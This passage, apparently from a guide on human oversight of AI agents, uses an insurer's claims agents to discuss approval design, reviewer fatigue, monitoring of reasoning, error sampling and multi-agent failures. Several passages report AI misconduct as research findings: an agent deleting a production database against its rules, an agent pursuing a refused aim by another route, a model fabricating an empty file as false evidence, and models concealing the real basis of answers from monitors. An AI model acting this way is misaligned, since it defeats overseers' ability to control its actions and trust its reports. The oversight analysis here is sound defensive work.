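2. How bad is the worst plausible result? If it is permanent but trivial, let the agent proceed. If the agent never has a good reason to take the action, block it in software.
3. Can a person decide before the wait itself does harm? If not, rely on an automatic limit.
4. Would the reviewer recognise a wrong action from what is on the screen? If not, change what is on the screen or find another safeguard, because approval will add only a signature.

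A person approves the actions that remain. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing this review by planting known errors, or "canaries", among the agent's outputs and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

For the insurer's three agents, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Can anyone undo it in time? | Worst plausible result | Could a reviewer spot an error? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
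| Intake agent builds a file | Yes, while the originals exist | A wrong decision later | Only by rereading the originals | No approval |
| Intake agent deletes original documents | No | Nobody can check or correct the decision | Not relevant | Block |
| Intake agent sends medical records to an outside expert | No | A stranger reads them | Yes, from the name and address | Approve each one |
| Assessment agent accepts a claim | Yes, until the money leaves | The insurer overpays | Usually | No approval |
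| Assessment agent refuses a lost-earnings claim | On appeal, but many claimants give up | A claimant goes without money owed | Only with the bank statements | Approve each one, with the statements on screen |
| Payment agent pays less than €20,000 | Sometimes | A limited loss | Usually | No approval, but a cap on the hourly total |
| Payment agent pays €20,000 or more | Rarely | A large loss | Yes, from the decision and the account details | Approve each one |

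Speed matters most for the payments. A family whose home has burned down needs a hotel tonight, so small payments go out without waiting for approval. The hourly cap limits the damage if the payment agent starts making errors overnight.

The reviewers can currently read 400 claims a week. Suppose the assessment agent refuses 150 lost-earnings claims a week, and that checking one against the bank statements takes twice as long as an ordinary review. Checking all of them would take as long as 300 ordinary reviews. If large payments and transfers of records take the time of another 60, the reviewers have time left for a random sample of 40 decisions. Suppose also that all 50 of the extra errors caused by average incomes are among the 150 refusals. The reviewers would then see all 50, whereas a random 4% sample contained about two, and even if they recognised only half, they would correct 25.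 However, the random sample would be much smaller, and it is the insurer's only way to check the decisions it does not hold for approval. Most of the work of checking refusals should become unnecessary once the file shows earnings for the period of the claim.

A limit on single actions can miss a combination of them. Five payments of €19,000 to one account would each stay under the limit, so the software should add up payments to the same account before applying it. Refusing a single action may also fail to stop an agent from pursuing the same aim. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A reviewer therefore needs a way to refuse the aim as well as the command, for example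 by telling the payment agent to send nothing more on that claim.

### How approval wears reviewers down

Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. They are then least prepared in the rare cases that matter most. Two related effects appear even in people who have kept their skills. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The other is a loss of attention that leads to rubber-stamping, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

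Recent figures suggest that the fatigue is severe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are able to refuse its proposals.

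Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

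Anthropic sells the agent and published the test to justify making the automated check its default. The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall within a session, because the stakes did not change, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may differ in other ways.

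Reviewers of finished code show a milder version of the trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code contributions from AI agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The contributions had not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents quite possibly improved, since their developers updated them during the year. If they did, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

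The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* give some idea of what reviewers do instead of reading everything. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from their own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

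- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". This developer could not have answered yes to the fourth question in the procedure above, despite being neither tired nor lazy. The study is too small to show how common the shortcuts are, and its participants were experienced and well-resourced, so other reviewers could be worse off.

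There is less evidence on loss of skill than on fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and developers' own reports that they find it hard to follow code they did not write. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions as it goes along, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This answer is plausible, but no measurements support it yet. The insurer could measure loss of skill by having reviewers decide some claims without the agents every month and tracking how well they do.

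### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer can look at three kinds of evidence about an agent's action: the action itself, the reasoning the agent wrote before taking it, and signals from inside the model.

The action is the most direct evidence, but many approval screens show it in a form that hides its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative (some reports count under both headings). For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the file. A better screen would name the files that the command will change or delete. Some tools also let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, according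 to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The insurer's reviewers could then correct an amount without rejecting the whole payment.

Many models write out their reasoning, often called chain of thought, while they work on a task. This text can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring that includes this text detects misbehaviour better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Most of the developers in the interviews do not read this text, and human reviewers who also skip it will gain less from it.

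The text can also be wrong about what produced the action. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023, and Anthropic again in 2025, that a model can take its answer from a hint in the question and then explain it with a logical argument that never mentions the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at several AI companies, recommends monitoring this text but warns that doing so will miss some misbehaviour. Monitoring may also become less useful, because training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide reasoning that looks harmful. Explanations written after the action deserve even less trust. Crane published the PocketOS agent's "confession", which lists the rules it broke, as evidence of what went wrong. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to his question, and it may be only a plausible story that fits the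 known facts.

Evidence from inside the model comes from interpretability, the study of the computations between a model's input and its output. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something specific, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. A probe might raise an alarm even when both the action and the reasoning look innocent. But it may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, and no alarm means only that the probe did not detect its target. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of the insurer's 30,000 weekly steps, it would produce 300 false alarms a week, enough to occupy most of the reviewers' time.

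Even if all three kinds of evidence were perfect, they would describe only one agent at a time. In the case of the photographer's refused claim, the assessment agent would honestly state in its reasoning that the claim exceeds the income in the file. A probe for deception would correctly find none in either agent, because the error arises when one agent leaves out information that the other needs.

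### Better approvals or fewer of them

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the reviewer's job. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor them. They would take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks, and nobody would approve work they benefit from. Employers would plant errors and track review times to notice when attention slips. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that slow them down. They drew the measures from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and have not tested them together on people who oversee agents.

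Other companies and researchers would stop asking people to approve most single actions. Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Anthropic went further in August 2026 and began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The software now lets most commands run, blocks those it classes as dangerous, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

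Anthropic's test gives this side a strong argument. The automated check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943, so a tired person clicking through requests adds almost nothing to a good classifier.

But 110 dangerous commands got past both. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it, down from 12%. A classifier that misses one kind of command may miss it for every customer, while human reviewers' mistakes vary from day to day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving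 actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review whose decisions they can't see the basis for. Rules that users write in advance are easier to understand, but may not fit a situation that comes up later.

A third option is batch review, in which a person looks at all the changes together after the agent finishes a unit of work. The reviewer makes fewer decisions and can see related actions side by side, such as the five payments of €19,000. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. It suits only work that the agent can hold back until the review or that someone can undo afterwards. At PocketOS, a batch review that evening would have happened after the agent had deleted the database.

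On this evidence, software should handle the routine approvals, and people should keep the few that pass all four questions. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. People also seem more useful when they review plans, judging by the 39% they reject, provided that software then checks whether the agent follows the plan.

An organisation can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, while keeping them stricter for risky or irreversible actions. Supporters call this graduated autonomy. The evidence of reliability must come from a source other than the approvals, because reviewers who approve 97% of requests will make almost any agent look reliable. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who train agents on such approvals may teach them to produce whatever tired people accept. The insurer should therefore keep holding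 lost-earnings refusals for approval until examiners who have not seen the agent's decisions work through a set of those claims from the original documents and reach the same answers as the agent.

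## Measuring the combined effect of many decisions

If reviewers check all 150 refusals of lost-earnings claims each week, the insurer still knows very little about its other 9,850 decisions. It can't read them all, but it can estimate from a sample how often the agents are wrong, and about whom. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define what counts as an error.
2. Draw a random sample of decisions.
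3. Establish the right answer for each one.
4. Compare the error rates of different groups.
5. Repeat the measurement and follow it over time.
6. Agree beforehand which result leads to which action, and who takes it.

### What a sample of 400 can tell

The insurer already counts a decision as wrong if a careful examiner would change it, but it still has to settle details such as whether a €5 underpayment counts. It should record wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. If wrong refusals rose from 100 to 150 a week while wrong payments fell from 100 to 50, the overall error rate would stay at 2%, but claimants would be much worse off.

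Suppose all ten reviewers spend their week on a random sample of 400 claims. The earlier approval scheme left time for only 40 random decisions a week, and at that pace everything below would take ten times as long. The sample has to include decisions that nobody has complained about. The insurer should draw the sample after the agents have decided, so that nobody can prepare the chosen cases.

At a true error rate of 2%, the sample holds 8 wrong decisions on average. Chance moves the result from week to week, and the standard error gives the typical size of that movement:

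standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

In about 95% of weeks, the reviewers will find between 3 and 13 wrong decisions. A manager who sees 4 one week and 12 the next may think the agents' error rate has tripled when it hasn't changed.

A weekly sample with no errors does not rule out many wrong decisions. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate compatible with such a sample is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 400 claims that is 0.75%, which would mean 75 wrong decisions a week. Only about 40 of the sampled claims come from people with irregular incomes, and finding no errors in those 40 would be compatible with an error rate as high as 7%, which is above the true rate of 6.5%.

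This assumes that someone can tell which sampled decisions are wrong. As Manheim and Homewood point out, auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened. If the 50 extra errors among claims with irregular incomes all come from the file's single income box, reviewers who rely on the file will miss every one of them and report an error rate of 1.5% for both groups. Sampling more claims would not help, because every file has the same defect. The examiners who set the reference answer should therefore work from the original documents, without seeing what the agents decided. Two of them should judge each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

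### Comparing groups

The next task is to find the gap between 1.5% and 6.5%. Analysts usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists (the power). The number of claims they need is then about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/w₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/w₂] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and w₁ and w₂ are each group's share of the sample. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power.

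| How the insurer draws 400 claims a week | Ordinary | Irregular incomes | Claims needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 360 | 40 | about 1,960 | 4.9 |
| Half from each group | 200 | 200 | about 475 | 1.2 |

Sampling each group separately is called stratification. It is quicker here because a simple random sample would include few claims from the small group. However, the raw error rate in a stratified sample can be misleading. A sample split evenly between the two groups would contain about 16 wrong decisions, or 4%. To recover the overall rate, the insurer weights each group's error rate by its share of all claims (0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 2%). The standard error of that estimate is only slightly higher than with a simple random sample, at 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.7.

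The five weeks are what the insurer needs for a 95% interval around the measured gap to exclude zero. A test that asks only whether the rates differ can be faster. The usual version combines both groups into one error rate, p̄, and calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

with n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of claims. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. With simple random sampling, this test reaches 80% power after about 1,000 claims, or two and a half weeks. With half the sample from each group it needs about 480, so stratification wins either way.

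How decisions are grouped can matter as much as the size of the sample. Under US guidance, a hiring process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to about 4 million applications to 156 employers, using data from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on online games. Across all positions together, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. This combined figure masked larger differences in some positions. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a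 quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Although the data can't show which applicants would have done the job well, these differences in who got a recommendation are enough for an overseer to decide where to look.

Each extra group tested adds another chance of a false alarm. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 17.6% failed before they corrected for the number of tests. The insurer would need a similar correction if it split its claims by income, age, region and type of claim. Each group would also contain fewer claims, so the insurer should choose a few splits where its hazard list gives it reason to expect problems.

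### Following the rate and deciding when to act

A control chart plots each week's error rate against limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. The most common limits are three standard deviations from the usual rate. For the insurer, the upper limit is 2% + 3 × 0.7% = 4.1%, so 17 wrong decisions in a sample of 400 would cross it.

Suppose the true rate rises to 3%, adding 100 wrong decisions every week. The sample would then contain 12 wrong decisions on average and would reach the alarm limit of 17 in only about one week in ten. The insurer would wait ten weeks on average for the alarm, and the agents would make about 1,000 extra wrong decisions before then. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but produce more false alarms.

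| Upper limit | Wrong decisions that trigger it | False alarms while the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm each week at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 17 | One week in 300 | About 10% |
| Two standard deviations | 14 | One week in 30 | About a third |

The insurer could use both limits, with the lower one prompting a larger sample and the higher one an investigation. Neither would have revealed the fault with irregular incomes if it had been there from the start, because the chart compares current results with past ones, which would also contain the fault.

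The insurer therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as the 3% its hazard list sets for any group of claimants. With 200 sampled claims a week from people with irregular incomes, one workable rule is to act when 11 or more were decided wrongly. This rule would trigger in about 4% of weeks if the true rate were 3%, and in about three weeks out of four at the actual rate of 6.5%. The result should go directly to the claims director, who can suspend automated decisions. If the director has to argue about the threshold after seeing the result, the agents will keep deciding claims in the meantime.

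### Harm that accumulates out of sight

Some systems produce the data that people use to check them, which can hide the systems' errors. The best-known case is the feedback loop in predictive policing, mentioned earlier. For example, two districts may have the same amount of crime, but officers have patrolled the first more heavily, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the second. The software sends 60% of patrols to the first district, about 60% of recorded offences again come from there, and the forecast looks accurate. Each patrol has a sensible justification and each recorded offence is real. The records omit the offences that officers missed in the second district, so checking the recorded ones cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires evidence that the forecasts did not influence, such as a survey of victims or some patrols assigned at random.

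An insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes has the same problem. Assume for simplicity that all 200 wrong decisions are refusals, and that ordinary claimants appeal half of the wrong refusals they receive while people with irregular incomes appeal one in ten. The insurer would then count 67 or 68 errors among ordinary claims and 6 or 7 among claims from people with irregular incomes. The measured error rates would be 0.75% and 0.65%, so the group with four times the actual error rate would appear to be treated slightly better.

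Permissions can add up as well. Suppose a manager lets the intake agent search the medical archive in March and send email to outside experts in June. Each request is modest and has a good reason. Together they allow the agent to send any claimant's medical records to any address, which nobody would have approved as a single request. If the insurer grants one new permission a fortnight and never withdraws any, it will have granted 26 after a year, which make 325 possible pairs. Reviewing requests one at a time won't reveal the risks that permissions create together. Somebody has to periodically list everything each agent can do, look for dangerous combinations, and remove permissions the agent no longer needs.

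### When many organisations use the same model

Aggregate effects can also extend beyond one company. If several insurers buy the same agents, a freelancer cannot escape the fault by changing insurer. Bommasani and colleagues define *algorithmic monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed formally in 2021 that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker but still leave society worse off, because all its users fail on the same cases.

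The pymetrics data show the effect among real applicants. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received four rejections, but 10% did. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in countries, jobs and hiring stages, but it makes the shared vendor a likely cause.

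Buying language models from different developers offers less protection against shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75 to the power 20) if the firms' choices had been independent.

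In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of development at which such agreement arises. They tested open models from ten developers before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The models chose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate more than half the time. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

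Most of that rise came from the post-trained models being better at matching skills to the job, rather than from bias, so they more often rejected the same weaker candidates. But the exclusion rate also ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. An employer who tested one model would find that it favors younger candidates, but not how many people nearly every model rejects. For this reason, Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits across firms.

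Shared errors also weaken the popular idea of having several models check each other. If k models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all have failed together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on one model were worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and that the group did no better than a single agent (67.6% against 70.2% correct).

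Using models from different developers may not restore much independence either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to expert human forecasters, although the test would probably have missed a small effect.

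Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, doubt that such numbers mean what they seem to. Some questions are harder than others, so even models with nothing in common will tend to fail on the same ones. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the agreement measured in earlier studies disappeared, and some of it reversed. But difficulty is awkward to measure, because researchers infer it from how many models get a question wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues still found signs of monoculture in a large and varied set of open models, but could not determine whether it was present in a set of mostly commercial ones.

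Their criticism matters less to an insurer that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes than to someone studying why models fail together. If the second model repeats half of the assessment agent's 200 weekly errors, 100 wrong decisions get past both each week, whether the models share a flaw or the claims are just difficult. The insurer can measure this overlap by running both models on claims whose right answer its examiners have established and counting the errors they share. No insurer can do the same for the whole market, because it sees only its own decisions. A regulator could, if every insurer ran its agents on the same test claims.

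### Letting AI summarise what agents do

Sampling estimates how often predefined errors occur. Other tools use AI models to read far more sessions than people could and look for patterns that nobody has defined yet.

The best-documented tool is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic to study conversations with its model Claude. A model first writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the descriptions into clusters. Another model titles and summarizes each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. For general research, Clio drops clusters that contain too few users and removes any summary that still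 seems to contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It has also found patterns that reading single conversations would have missed. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff who investigated found a coordinated network producing spam and banned it.

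Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several limits to Clio. It finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it may miss a single case of extreme misuse, and a clean result does not prove that something is absent. The models it uses can misread sarcasm or give a mixed cluster too broad a title. The test with artificial conversations also provides little evidence of how well Clio detects harmful behaviour that someone is trying to hide.

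In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR run their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher receives only categories and percentages. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The privacy protection may also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of the system, though an audit that Anthropic commissioned for the pilot had failed to identify any users.

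Several newer tools apply the idea to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) describes sorting 20,000 real agent sessions by subject and task. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises each action by its purpose and leaves out project details, so two agents looking for a function in different programs end up in the same cluster. In *Taxi* (2026), clusters of agents' steps exposed five faults that didn't show up in success rates, because the agents often finished their tasks anyway. One agent had widened an investigation beyond the target its user had set. Another kept trying to use a tool that wasn't installed, then gave up on that line of work. These examples are anecdotes from the tool's users and don't show how many faults the clusters missed.

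The insurer could run such a tool on the agents' logs, but its usefulness would depend on how finely it sorts them. With twenty clusters, each would hold an average of 500 of the week's 10,000 claims, and the 50 extra wrong refusals could go unnoticed in a cluster called "refused lost-earnings claims". A finer sort might produce a cluster of claims from freelancers who asked for more than their average income. The examiners could not tell from its title that the refusals were wrong, because the agents' reasoning treats the average as correct, but they would know which claims to sample next. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly advises capturing a behaviour in more than one way before drawing conclusions from it.

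### Late answers, missing groups and the person behind the average

Some organisations cannot find out whether a decision was right, or have to wait to find out. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and an insurer may wait months for the result of an appeal. Where experts disagree, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. If two examiners agree that 5 of 400 decisions are wrong and disagree about 6 more, the error rate is between 1.25% and 2.75%, before accounting for sampling error.

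Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge share errors. If the insurer uses an AI judge to save time, it should first compare the judge's verdicts with those of human examiners on several hundred claims.

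Overseers can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct decision in each case. Gaube and colleagues include departures from the expected distribution of outputs among the cues overseers can watch. The insurer knows at once how many claims its agents refuse in each group, across all 10,000 claims rather than just a sample. A higher refusal rate for one group does not prove that the agents make more mistakes about it, but a sudden jump is a good reason to examine more of that group's claims by hand.

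Information about which groups people belong to may be harder to get. Income type is in the insurer's files, but ethnicity probably is not, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. Asking people to volunteer it produces incomplete data. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated theirs. They expect this made them underestimate the harm.

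The insurer could get around this problem by testing the system with pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name, much as Bone and colleagues changed only the name or graduation date on a candidate's profile. This isolates the effect of the name and requires no data about real people's ethnicity. It would miss a disparity that arises because real claimants from one group more often have seasonal work, so the insurer would still need to check the error rate by income type.

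The last objection is that measuring an error rate does nothing for the person who was wronged. The sample misses most of the wrong decisions, and if the photographer's claim is one of those, she gains nothing from the insurer knowing its error rate, however accurately. Measurement helps her only if the insurer uses it to look for other victims. Once the examiners discover that relying on average incomes causes wrong refusals, the insurer can search its records for every lost-earnings claim it refused on that basis and decide those claims again from the bank statements. If the fault had lasted ten weeks, about 500 people would be owed a new decision, and most of them would never have been sampled.

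## Testing and watching how agents affect one another

The insurer's examiners can tell that 6.5% of its decisions about people with irregular incomes are wrong, but they can't tell which agent its engineers should fix. The intake and assessment agents would each pass a test if tested separately, because the fault appears only when they work together.

### Alone, then together

By definition, emergent behaviour is absent when each part runs alone, which suggests a test:

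1. Describe the behaviour precisely enough for a log to show it, for example "refuses a lost-earnings claim that the bank statements support".
2. Run each agent alone on cases with known answers, and give it the inputs that a faultless colleague would supply.
3. Connect the agents and run the same cases.
4. Compare the result with what the agents' separate errors would add up to.

If two agents in a chain err independently at rates a and b, and either error makes the result wrong, the chain should fail at a rate of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose the insurer tests 200 valid lost-earnings claims from freelancers. When each agent is tested alone, the intake agent miscalculates 2 files (1%), and the assessment agent, working from full bank statements, wrongly refuses 4 claims (2%). The formula predicts a failure rate of about 3%, or 6 claims. If the connected agents refuse 70, about 64 of those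 refusals come from the exchange between them. The engineers can confirm this by sending the full statements through the same connection and checking that refusals fall back to about 6.

The result of step 2 depends on which inputs the engineers choose. If they tested the assessment agent alone on the file that gives only an average income, it would refuse the same claims, and they would blame the wrong part. Similarly, a pricing agent with no competitor will charge what a monopolist would, so its solo run should include a rival whose prices never respond to the agent's.

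A bias that several agents share is an aggregate effect if its harms only add up. If three insurers' agents each wrongly refuse 5% of freelancers' claims, together they refuse more people than one does, but connecting the agents would not change how many claims they refuse.

Panels of agents are harder to classify. Suppose three agents vote on each claim and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% of claims. If they all fail on the same claims, the panel will be wrong on 10%. This is the problem of correlated errors again, though it may look like a failure of teamwork. If the agents discuss each claim first and the panel is then wrong on 15%, the discussion has added errors that no agent makes alone.

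Overload is a borderline case. Five agents that each request 5 units from a server with a capacity of 20 will overload it, though none could do so alone. This is emergent by the definition, but engineers could predict it by adding up the agents' requests from solo runs. If that total exceeds 20, a bigger server would help. If the total is within capacity but the connected agents still exceed it, they are reacting to one another and may request more on a bigger server too.

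### Errors that grow along a chain

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes how a wrong output from one agent becomes a valid-looking input for the next. It cites a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In another study, of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few earlier errors.

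Their most vivid example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them it was not real. o3 might well have invented the list on its own, but the false evidence and the four-day search resulted from the agents' interactions.

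*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 kinds of group failure in simulations. In one simulation, a chain of three agents turned a technical product report into an advertisement. An "engineer" interpreted the report, a "designer" wrote copy from the interpretation, and a "product manager" polished the copy without seeing the report. The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products, and GPT-5 scored how far the result had drifted from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The five products' averages ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, a range that covers missing constraints and severe inaccuracies. Of 61 changes in meaning, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations and only two were fabrications.

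Every run used all three agents, so the scores don't show how much of the drift came from the handoffs. A single agent writing advertisements straight from the report would probably exaggerate too. The large share of omissions is more relevant to the insurer, where the fault is also an omission because June's earnings never reach the agent that needs them.

### Following the majority or the expert

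In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had ten agents judge a false news story. Seven relied on popular sources and three on specialist ones, and a summarising agent gave the verdict after five rounds. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs.

In a related experiment, a moderator chose between two remedies for an overheating phone, and the correct one was a software patch. When the moderator initially favoured the patch but seven of the ten advisers opposed it, the moderator changed sides in all four runs. When it began with the wrong remedy and the majority was right, it changed sides in three of four runs. Following a majority is therefore not always a fault, and a test should include cases in which the majority is wrong.

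The cleanest comparison tested deference to authority. Five agents prepared a treatment plan in sequence. One applied the clinical guidelines correctly, but the next, which the researchers had prompted to act as a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse plan. The last two agents audited the plan and wrote the final version. When their instructions did not describe the clinician as an authority, they chose the correct plan in all ten runs. When the instructions emphasised the clinician's experience, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong. Because the researchers scripted the bad advice, the experiment does not measure how often agents give such advice, but it shows that a short description of a colleague can disable two checks at once. If the insurer adds an agent to check refusals, the new agent's prompt should not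 call the assessment agent "expert" or "senior".

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents answer before seeing one another's answers, and that designers vary which agent speaks first. They also suggest assigning one agent to dissent.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

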